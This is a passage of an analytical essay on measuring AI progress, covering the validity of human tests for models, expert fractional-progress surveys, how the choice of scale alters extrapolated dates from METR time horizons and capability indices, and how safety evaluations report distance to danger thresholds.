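Small differences between models become large when all 16 answers must be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind under this stricter requirement. Scores would have dropped further if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then have only a 61% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. In practice, a model tends to repeat its errors on the same questions.

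The best models are 14 points short of 100%, which is not necessarily the human score. On a single try, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than any of the five best models. Nobody measured how often one person would get all 16 answers right. All four people were right on 63% of the questions, but this doesn't show how often one person would be right four times. The test therefore measures how reliable the models are, but not how far they are from human reliability.

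### Whether human tests are valid for machines

People and models also had difficulty with different questions. In Kelly and colleagues' results, people did worst on mathematics (76%) and reasoning (77%) and best on questions about pictures (84%). The models averaged 98% on mathematics and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Some of this may come from the choice of questions, since at least one model had to get each question wrong for it to be included. But a single Rasch-type scale requires questions to have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, and these results don't fit that requirement.

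Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead. Test makers choose and score questions to suit a particular human population, and the scores may not mean the same thing outside it.

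Their main requirement is measurement invariance. Two test-takers with the same level of a trait must have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Personality tests are an example of what can go wrong without measurement invariance. These tests often include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, so a model that gives the same answer to everything scores near the middle of the scale. The average person also scores near the middle, so the model appears to have a human-like personality.

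Zhou and colleagues defend measuring people and machines on common scales, without assuming that the two have the same mental structure. They rate what each task requires, and treat two abilities as distinct if a task could require a lot of one and little of the other. Romero and colleagues add that people and AI systems often fail on the same tasks, given a good measure of difficulty. They cite research in which models failed more often at simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, as the tasks got harder for people.

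Sühr and colleagues' objection is strongest against claims about traits, and they accept that comparing results on human tests can be informative. Checking a given set of tax returns is enough to show whether a model prepares them as accurately as the median accountant, but claiming that the model is as intelligent as that accountant would require evidence that the test measures intelligence in both.

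## Expert estimates of the fraction of the way covered

Some researchers have asked experts directly how far AI has come toward human level. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher until 1993, guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other AI veterans at a conference he attended roughly agreed.

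Hanson kept asking experts he met at talks and workshops until 2017, and about 15 answered. These are some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, compiled by a research group that studies AI forecasts:

| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% |
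| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level at the start |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% |

Hanson wanted experts to judge each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight people can define a field by the problems it solved. He concluded that if progress of 5–10% of the way in twenty years was typical, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

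### From a fraction to a date

If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in n years, and it continues at the same rate, the whole distance takes n / f years. The time left is

years remaining = n / f − n

If an expert said in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in 20 years, the whole distance would take 20 / 0.05 = 400 years at that rate, leaving 380 to go. From 2020, 372 years would remain, which is also the median for Hanson's whole sample in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI).

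Because the formula divides by the fraction, a small change in a low estimate changes the forecast a lot. After twenty years of work, an estimate of 20% leaves 80 more years, 10% leaves 180, 5% leaves 380 and 1% leaves 1,980. If an expert can't decide between 1% and 5%, the two forecasts differ by 1,600 years.

AI Impacts says its dates assume that progress continues at its average past rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The second assumption is doubtful because a few very successful subfields might be enough, or AI might need a subfield that doesn't exist yet. The first requires each percentage point in an expert's estimate to represent the same amount of progress.

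### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents gave the area they had worked in longest and the number of years they had worked in it. AI Impacts then asked them how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from where it stood then to the level at which software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area".

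AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers. It left out those that put an area at 100% or more, because it wanted to know how much time remained.

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| All in the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 |

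AI Impacts also reports a median of 32 years for people who named a broad area, such as machine learning, and 44 years for those who named a narrow one, such as robotics. But it counts 69 people in the broad group and 70 in the narrow, a total of 139, not 107. Either some people are in both groups or one of the counts is wrong, so this comparison deserves little weight.

### Why the answers differ so much

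If progress accelerates, veterans and newcomers could give different answers even if they agreed about everything. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in its first 15 years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all 20 years has seen 15% covered, and at that rate the remaining 85% would take about 113 more years. A researcher who arrived five years ago has seen only the faster progress, which would cover the same remainder in about 43 years.

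Some evidence supports this explanation. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it. In Hanson's sample, all four reports of acceleration date from 2014 to 2016, and three of the four experts placed the acceleration within the previous five years. However, AI Impacts notes that newcomers might also overrate the progress they have seen.

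Sampling probably matters too. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson asked his question in conversation, that the answers matched his own view, and that he may have happened to meet people from slow subfields. Limiting the 2016 survey to people with Hanson's twenty years of experience raises its median from 36 to 142 years, but leaves only eight people. For someone with exactly twenty years in a field, 142 years corresponds to an answer of about 12%, compared with 5% for Hanson's median. Two small groups could easily differ that much by chance.

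Respondents may also have different scales in mind. Grace suggested that some might expect the fraction covered to grow exponentially without thinking of that as acceleration. For example, a researcher might say that her field has come 5% of the way and expect this share to double every ten years. She could call that steady progress because the growth rate is constant. Her field would then reach human level in about 43 years, whereas Hanson's formula gives 380 years.

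### What "10% of the distance" means

Neither survey told respondents how to measure distance. A speech recognition researcher might have started when programs got 40% of words wrong, compared with 20% now and 5% for people. That researcher could answer that the field has covered 57% of the distance, measured in percentage points (20 of 35), or 33%, measured in halvings of the error rate (one of three).

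Other researchers might think of the number of unsolved problems, or the work needed to solve them. Some might first guess how many years remain and then choose a percentage to match, in which case dividing by the fraction only recovers their original guess.

Cardie said in 2013 that language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, and Kautz said 10% in 2016. A reader can't tell from these percentages whether the two disagreed about how good the programs were or how good people are, or agreed on both and used different scales.

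Psychologists faced the same problem with sensation. In the 1950s Stevens, who had earlier classified the types of scale, used a method called direct magnitude estimation, in which he played tones to people and asked them to give each one a number in proportion to its loudness. The average answers were quite regular, roughly doubling each time the energy of the sound rose tenfold. Stevens took the numbers as a ratio scale of sensation, but regular answers don't show that a tone people call "20" sounds twice as loud as one they call "10".

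In 1996, the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens proposed a way to check whether people's ratio judgments behave like numbers. A listener adjusts a tone until it sounds twice as loud as the original, then adjusts the result until it sounds three times as loud as that. If the listener has a consistent ratio scale, doing the steps in the opposite order should lead to the same tone. If the listener's number words also have their normal meaning, both routes should lead to the tone the listener calls six times as loud as the original. Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhammer ran this experiment in 2000. The order of the steps made little difference, but the combined result didn't match "six times as loud". People seemed to have a consistent sense of loudness ratios, but their "twice" and "three times" did not behave like the numbers 2 and 3.

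An expert's "10%" may likewise not mean one tenth of the way, even if the expert uses it consistently. A similar doubt applies to ratings of life satisfaction. Because these ratings predict events such as quitting a job, some researchers concluded that people can sense and report a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. Pedersen and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted, because a rating can predict events without measuring feelings.

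AI experts also had a harder task than Stevens's listeners, who could hear the tones again. The experts had to remember what their field could do up to twenty years earlier, then compare the progress since with the progress still needed to reach human level, which no AI system had yet made.

### Asking which gap is larger

A survey could ask experts only which of two capability gaps is larger, instead of asking for percentages. Their answers would support a scale with roughly equal units if they met the ordered-differences condition. This condition requires that if two adjacent gaps are each larger than their counterparts in another adjacent pair, their total can't be smaller than that pair's total.

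Researchers could collect six sets of work on the same programming tasks, five from AI systems of different years and one from a human professional. They would remove the names, since a new version number might make an advance seem bigger. Each expert would rank the six sets by quality and then judge which gaps in quality are larger. Six sets have 15 gaps between them, which can be paired in 105 ways. In 55 of those pairs, one gap contains the other, so the ranking already determines which is larger. Experts would need to judge only the other 50 pairs, few enough to repeat a week later to see how often they contradict themselves by accident.

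If an expert broke the condition more often than such accidents could explain, no set of numbers would represent that expert's judgments, and their percentage estimate would mean little. If the experts were each consistent but disagreed with each other, each would have a separate scale. The survey could also ask for the usual percentage. Someone who says AI has come 30% of the way, but judges the gap already covered to be larger than the one that remains, is not using percentages in the ordinary sense.

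Lewis (2026) is fairly hopeful about such comparisons, arguing in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that people can roughly order gaps by size even in vague concepts. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger than the first. If so, the United States is less than halfway from Iceland to North Korea, although nobody can say whether it is 5% or 30% of the way.

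That kind of answer would be useful for AI, but democracy is an easy case because the two gaps are so unequal. Lewis notes that people's intuitions about AI differ widely. He also says that intuition may compress large differences, as eyes and ears do with light and sound. If so, experts could agree on every comparison and still have a scale that is close to the logarithm of whatever matters in practice.

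### Asking for dates

Asking experts for a date avoids the problem of each expert using a private scale, because years are equal units, but it doesn't make their answers stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

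An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. The wording may have changed how people thought about the question, but only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the one about occupations came after questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon.

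Forecasts varied with the form of the question, even when the event was the same. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and others gave the probability for fixed years. The combined forecast was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the same effect in the raw answers. The median respondent asked for a year put the 50% chance 20 years away, but the median respondent asked about the next 20 years gave a 30% chance. When he combined tasks and occupations and took medians, the 50% date became 2073. He also found that the much earlier date for tasks had received far more publicity than the date for occupations.

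The 2023 survey repeated the question about fractions. The answers implied a median of 19 years to human level in the respondents' own areas, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including it moves the date by which experts see an even chance of AGI from 2050 to the late 2050s.

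Another of the panel's questions shows how easily readers can misinterpret a percentage. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a description gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of the same thing. The institute corrected its wording.

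### The case for expert judgment

Experts know things that benchmarks don't measure, such as whether a new method has removed an old obstacle or only improved a score. Hanson's question also has the advantage of being about the past. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and Grace notes that extrapolating from past progress may correct for this.

The two approaches have also agreed at times. In 2016, the median answer to the direct question was 36 years from 2020 until machines could do every task, the same as the fractions implied. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agreement depends on using the question about tasks instead of the one about occupations.

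Experts' short-term forecasts have a mixed record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. In late 2025 the institute's panel did worse on a test of hard programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

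Experts also disagree widely about the longer term. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

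Accurate short-term forecasts don't necessarily make someone's predicted date for human-level AI more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI soon predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it much later.

Fractions are harder to check than dates or scores. At a constant rate, Kautz's estimate of 10% for language implied human level in 2196. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025, judged against a well-educated adult. If their tests are a fair standard, the extrapolated date was about 170 years too late. But Kautz had noticed acceleration, and his 10% could still have been correct if the field took twenty years to cover the first 10% and only nine to cover the rest, which would be twenty times as fast. Without an agreed scale of distance, nobody can tell whether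 he underestimated the progress already made in language processing or the field sped up that much.

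## How the choice of scale changes forecast dates

Hanson's survey turned a fraction of the distance into a date. Forecasters who work from test results usually do the same by plotting the scores, drawing a straight line through them and reading off when the line reaches a target. Before drawing the line, they have to choose a scale for the vertical axis.

That choice can't affect when an AI system actually reaches the target. If a model first completes 10,000-minute tasks in March 2027, the logarithm of task length also first reaches log 10,000 in March 2027. But the choice has a large effect on the forecast. Let g be any increasing transformation of the score. The forecaster assumes that g(score) rises by the same amount every month,

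g(score) = a + bt

and solves for the time t at which it equals g(target). If g leaves the score unchanged, the score grows in a straight line. If g is the logarithm, the score grows exponentially, and if g is the square root, the score eventually grows with the square of time. To choose an axis for a straight-line forecast is to choose a growth law.

Suppose two measurements are taken n months apart, and the progress between them covers a fraction f of the distance from the first measurement to the target. If progress continues at the same rate, the target is n/f − n months away, as in Hanson's extrapolation. Changing the scale can give f any value between 0 and 1, so the same two measurements can produce a forecast of one day or a thousand years.

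### From four minutes to a month of work

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, show how much the choice of scale matters. METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released 35 months later in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes. Suppose the target is a month of full-time work, or about 10,000 minutes.

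| What rises steadily | Share of the way covered | Time left from February 2026 | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 7% | 38 years | 2064 |
| Square root of minutes | 25% | 8.6 years | 2034 |
| Number of doublings | 66% | 18 months | Mid-2027 |
| −1 / minutes | 99.5% | 5 or 6 days | February 2026 |

Measured in minutes, the horizon grew by about 20 a month and was 9,281 short of 10,000. Measured in doublings, it gained one every 4.7 months and needed 3.8 more to get there. On the last scale, it would have become infinite about ten hours after passing 10,000 minutes.

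All four curves pass through the same two measurements, so only other data can tell them apart. Here are the curves' values for two models released in between, next to METR's estimates from January 2026:

| Model | METR's estimate | Steady minutes | Steady doublings | Steady −1/minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 480 | 130 | 12 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 590 | 290 | 22 |

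The 2064 date is not a serious forecast. The exponential curve, which assumes steady doublings, comes closest to the two models' horizons but is too high for both, which suggests that the horizon grew more slowly at first and faster later.

The date also depends on which years the forecaster uses to estimate the growth rate. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the remaining 3.8 doublings would finish in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027, respectively. Using an older set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, which would move the June 2027 date to October 2027.

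Measurement error affects forecast dates much more on some scales than on others. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With GPT-4 held at 4 minutes, that range puts the target 5 to 28 months away if progress is measured in doublings, and 4.5 to 90 years away if it is measured in minutes.

### Percentage scores

OpenAI's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness were 62.7% in September 2026 and 70.3% in November. A straight line through them reaches 95% in six or seven months and 100% in about eight. On a log-odds scale, a straight line through the same scores takes about a year to reach 95% and nearly two years to reach 99%. The human standard on this benchmark is 100%, which the log-odds scale puts infinitely far away because the odds of certain success are infinite. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had already scored 100% in the harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

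Near the bottom of a test, extrapolating on the log-odds scale gives an earlier date than extrapolating the raw score. If a score rises from 1% to 5% in a year, it will reach 50% in another 11 years if the raw score keeps rising at the same rate, but in less than two if the log-odds do.

Neither linear nor log-odds extrapolation would have worked well on ARC-AGI-3 earlier in the year. OpenAI's scores rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Extending that trend to November gives an impossible 118% on a linear scale and 97% on a log-odds scale.

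### Forecasts from a capability index

Ho and colleagues extended the research version of the ECI in a straight line, at its past rate of 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). The best model would then score about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. To make the number easier to interpret, they converted it into a time horizon, using a formula fitted to METR's data for a capability score C:

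horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The published forecast is 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. For a score of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published forecast is therefore probably in weeks of 168 hours and based on an unrounded score closer to 4.5. Reading "17 weeks" as working time would underestimate the forecast by a factor of about four.

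The uncertainty also looks much wider in weeks than on the index. The interval for the three-year gain runs from about 1.35 to 2 units on the index. In weeks, the top of the interval is more than 11 times the bottom, because the formula multiplies task length by 40 for each added index unit.

A horizon of 10,000 minutes corresponds to a score of about 3.74. If scores rise by 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025, they reach that level in mid-2027, the same date that steady doublings of the horizon give. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the formula assumes that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the index.

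Ho and colleagues caution that their forecast ignores what drives the trend. Their separate analysis of compute allows a rough forecast that includes the drivers. They modelled capability as

C = k ln(training compute) + b

where b rises as algorithms improve. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168, and they found that b rose by about 0.30 a year. Going from a horizon of 719 minutes to 10,000 takes about 0.71 index units, which would require 70 times the training compute if algorithms stayed the same. The date then depends on how fast developers increase compute:

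| Growth in training compute | Index gain per year | Time from 719 to 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year, close to the historical rate | 0.55 | 16 months |
| 2 times a year | 0.41 | 21 months |
| None | 0.30 | 29 months |

The first row reproduces the simple trend because the estimate of algorithmic progress came from the same index. The other rows show how much later the target would arrive if developers ran short of chips or money, which a straight-line trend can't do. These figures are rough because estimates of k for the three Llama families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the last row anywhere from 21 to 33 months.

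*METR Time Horizons* used a similar argument to predict that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and once it took a large share of their compute, they would no longer be able to increase it so quickly. The horizon would then go back to doubling every seven months. This had not happened by late 2026, when The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

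### Growth faster than exponential

In faster-than-exponential growth, also called superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one's time, infinitely many doublings take

D + Dr + Dr² + … = D / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings take 47 months in total. If the first doubling starts in February 2026, the curve goes to infinity at the end of 2029.

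| Each doubling shorter by | Months to a work-month | Months to 1,000 work-years | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 81 | Never |
| 5% | 17 | 55 | 93 |
| 10% | 15 | 39 | 47 |
| 15% | 14 | 29 | 31 |

The four curves reach month-long tasks within four months of each other, a gap well within current measurement error. Their dates for longer tasks differ by years. Recent data are therefore little help in choosing a curve for the forecasts where the choice matters most.

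A system with finite ability can have an infinite time horizon. Suppose longer tasks are harder, but difficulty levels off at M, so that a task of length t has difficulty M − c/t. A system with ability θ then has a horizon of c / (M − θ). If θ rises at a steady rate, it reaches M at a finite date. The horizon becomes infinite on that date, with no jump in ability, because length alone no longer makes any task too hard for the system.

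Difficulty might level off as tasks get longer. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common view that a system that can plan and correct errors well enough to do tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces, while a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide. If all long projects could be divided this way, systems that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. She doubts it will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on.

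A reader of Todd's essay objected that being able to finish a feature in several weeks doesn't make junior programmers as good as senior ones at guiding a million-line software project. This is a good objection to the idea that difficulty stops rising after a few weeks, though difficulty could still level off later.

AI could also speed up the research that improves AI, in which case ability itself would rise faster and faster. On a chart of time horizons, this would look the same as difficulty levelling off as tasks get longer, since both make the curve bend upwards.

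### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has relied heavily on METR's time horizon measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The group's original AI Futures Model forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic gains) such a system would need.

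AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. By the group's Q3.5 update, in November 2026, all its authors had come to think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

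Their main evidence was METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Readers can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

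The claim of "twice the rate" compares gains at different levels of a capability index, so it depends on the index having equal units. The cause of the speed-up matters even more for a forecast. If AI is accelerating AI research, progress should keep getting faster. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, progress could continue at the new rate without accelerating further. He notes that nobody attributed OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, which were much weaker then.

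Estimates of how much AI helps researchers are also uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd cites an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Todd thinks that gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. METR's Thomas Kwa later argued from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

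Critics have also compared the AI 2027 scenario's superexponential curve with results. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. A commenter there pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached about one hour at 80%, two doublings short of four hours. Another commenter noted that the scenario required 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

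Naam found that the scenario's figures were 111 and 114 times as long as the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. Both findings count against using the curve to forecast what AI will do inside companies. They are weaker evidence about the horizon on METR's tasks, which are tidier than most real work. Mowshowitz puts the doubling of research speed at Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

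The forecast date also depends on the rest of the model. METR's *Notes* list a simpler model by Kwa, based on the AI Futures Model but with only eight parameters. In February 2026, it forecast 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. This milestone is more demanding than an Automated Coder, so the two dates don't directly contradict each other.

### How earlier extrapolations turned out

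*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) first reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, so the estimate is now old enough to test. A forecaster could test it by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 and trying to predict the 719 minutes that METR measured a year later.

| Assumption | Forecast for February 2026 | When it reaches 719 minutes | Error |
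|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain in minutes per month as since GPT-4 | 87 minutes | 2048 | 22 years late |
| Doubling every 7 months | 186 minutes | March 2027 | 14 months late |
| Doubling every 4 months | 430 minutes | May 2026 | 3 months late |

The forecast based on a seven-month doubling time is below even 318 minutes, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. An exponential did far better than a straight line, but the long-run rate was too slow. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that the doubling time might have shortened to about four months in 2024, though they had few models from which to estimate it.

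If task length doubled every four months, models would be able to finish tasks of about 25 hours by September 2026. If it doubled every seven months, they would reach about 6 hours. GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks of about 40 hours. METR had added much longer tasks to its test set before that figure was produced, so the new tasks could explain part of the difference.

Experts' adjustments to the trend were also too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Extending the old trend would have given slightly less than 20 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours, her original 80th percentile, three months before the end of the year.

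Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the index's trend as if it were September 2024. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that barely existed when the forecast started. They acknowledge that they deliberately chose a bad moment to forecast from, but a forecaster can't know in advance which moments are bad.

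### What can justify a scale

The most direct test of a growth law is whether it predicts new data, but passing that test doesn't establish that the chosen scale has equal units of capability. "The logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line" and "the horizon rises exponentially" are the same forecast, and restating it on any other scale doesn't change the dates. If one version comes true, so do all the others, so the result can't show which scale has equal units.

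The choice of held-out data also matters. Nguyen and Fithian tested their model on tasks left out of the fitting, and Ho and colleagues set aside 40% of the models with known horizons to test their conversion formula. These tests show whether a method can fill gaps in existing data, but not whether next year's models will continue the trend. METR found that an exponential fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (the curve produced when −1/minutes rises at a steady rate). But that comparison ended before the growth that made the seven-month forecast too low.

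METR also rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later flattens toward a ceiling, because the horizon had shown no sign of slowing. It also said that small changes in early data could produce very different ceilings. That is a reason not to estimate the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the horizon will grow without one.

The way researchers score forecasts can favour one scale over another. Suppose two models turn out to have horizons of 10 and 1,000 minutes. One forecaster predicted 20 and 1,000, and another predicted 10 and 900. The first has the smaller error in minutes, but the second has the smaller error in doublings. Measuring how many months early or late each forecast was avoids this problem, because changing the scale does not change the dates.

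A causal model gives forecasters a better reason to expect a trend to continue or bend than simply extending the line does. If developers' spending on chips drives the trend, for example, forecasters can look at planned data centres. Kaplan calls prediction loss an excellent research tool partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Still, each causal link needs its own curve, from money to compute, from compute to capability and from capability to faster research. Researchers have tested the first links much more than the last.

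Agreement between measures is useful evidence if they don't share tests or assumptions. The logarithm of METR's horizon correlates well with Ho and colleagues' index (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks with enough data. Progress on both measures also sped up in 2024, by a factor of 1.95 on the index and about 1.75 on the horizon. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML, the one measure it checked that didn't show a speedup, may differ because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But two measures can agree even if both are logarithms, or both are squares, of what people care about.

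A sudden change in speed is less sensitive to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Suppose the horizon is 10 minutes when its doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.5. It grows by about 1 minute a month just before the change and about 2 just after. The rate doubles whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings, and it would double on any smooth scale that isn't flat at that point. A scale with a bend at 10 minutes could create or hide such a jump. This matters for METR's results because its tasks change from one source to another near the point where growth sped up. Researchers also have to average over many months on each side of a change, and those averages depend on the scale.

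### Time lags

A claim that one model is eight months behind another does not require a scale with equal units. The lag is the time between the date when the leading models first reached some level and the date when the later model reached it. Any increasing transformation of the scale keeps those two levels equal, so the dates stay the same.

Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26 on Ho and colleagues' index in May 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored slightly higher, 2.28, in December 2024, so Claude Opus 4 was about five months behind on this measure. Squaring every score, or taking logarithms, would not change this lag.

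Gaps between releases make some lags less exact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 in February 2025, between o1-mini (2.16, September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). Measured from o1's release, the lag was two or three months. If the best unreleased models improved steadily between September and December, one of them reached 2.22 around late October, which would make the lag four months. The four-month estimate depends on the scale, because it assumes that 2.22 is halfway between the other two scores in time as well as on the index.

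Ho and colleagues also estimated lags by dividing a difference in scores by the rate of progress. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Unlike reading the dates directly from past results, this method requires equal units.

A lag can be measured only for levels that the leading models have already reached. Todd reports that on Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. No earlier model had reached its level, so the six-month figure comes from extending the old trend, and a different scale could give a different number. A claim that AI is three years behind people at a skill it has not yet matched also depends on extending a trend, and could also change with the scale.

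Lags also depend on the test, since a model can be two months behind in mathematics and a year behind in coding. The same lag can also mean different gaps in capability. A model seven months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long if horizons double every seven months, but only a quarter as long if they double every three and a half months.

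## How safety evaluations report capability

AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or speeding up AI research. The main result is usually whether the model can do some specified thing. This threshold finding compares the model's capability with one fixed level, so it requires knowing only which is higher, not by how much.

Safety reports also describe how far a model is below a threshold, how fast new models are approaching it, and how many times more productive models make people. A ranking of models isn't enough to support these claims. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30 on a test with a danger threshold of 50. All three are below the threshold on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. But the order doesn't show whether reaching the threshold will take two more years, because going from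 30 to 50 may be much easier or harder than going from 10 to 30.

### Thresholds and when to test again

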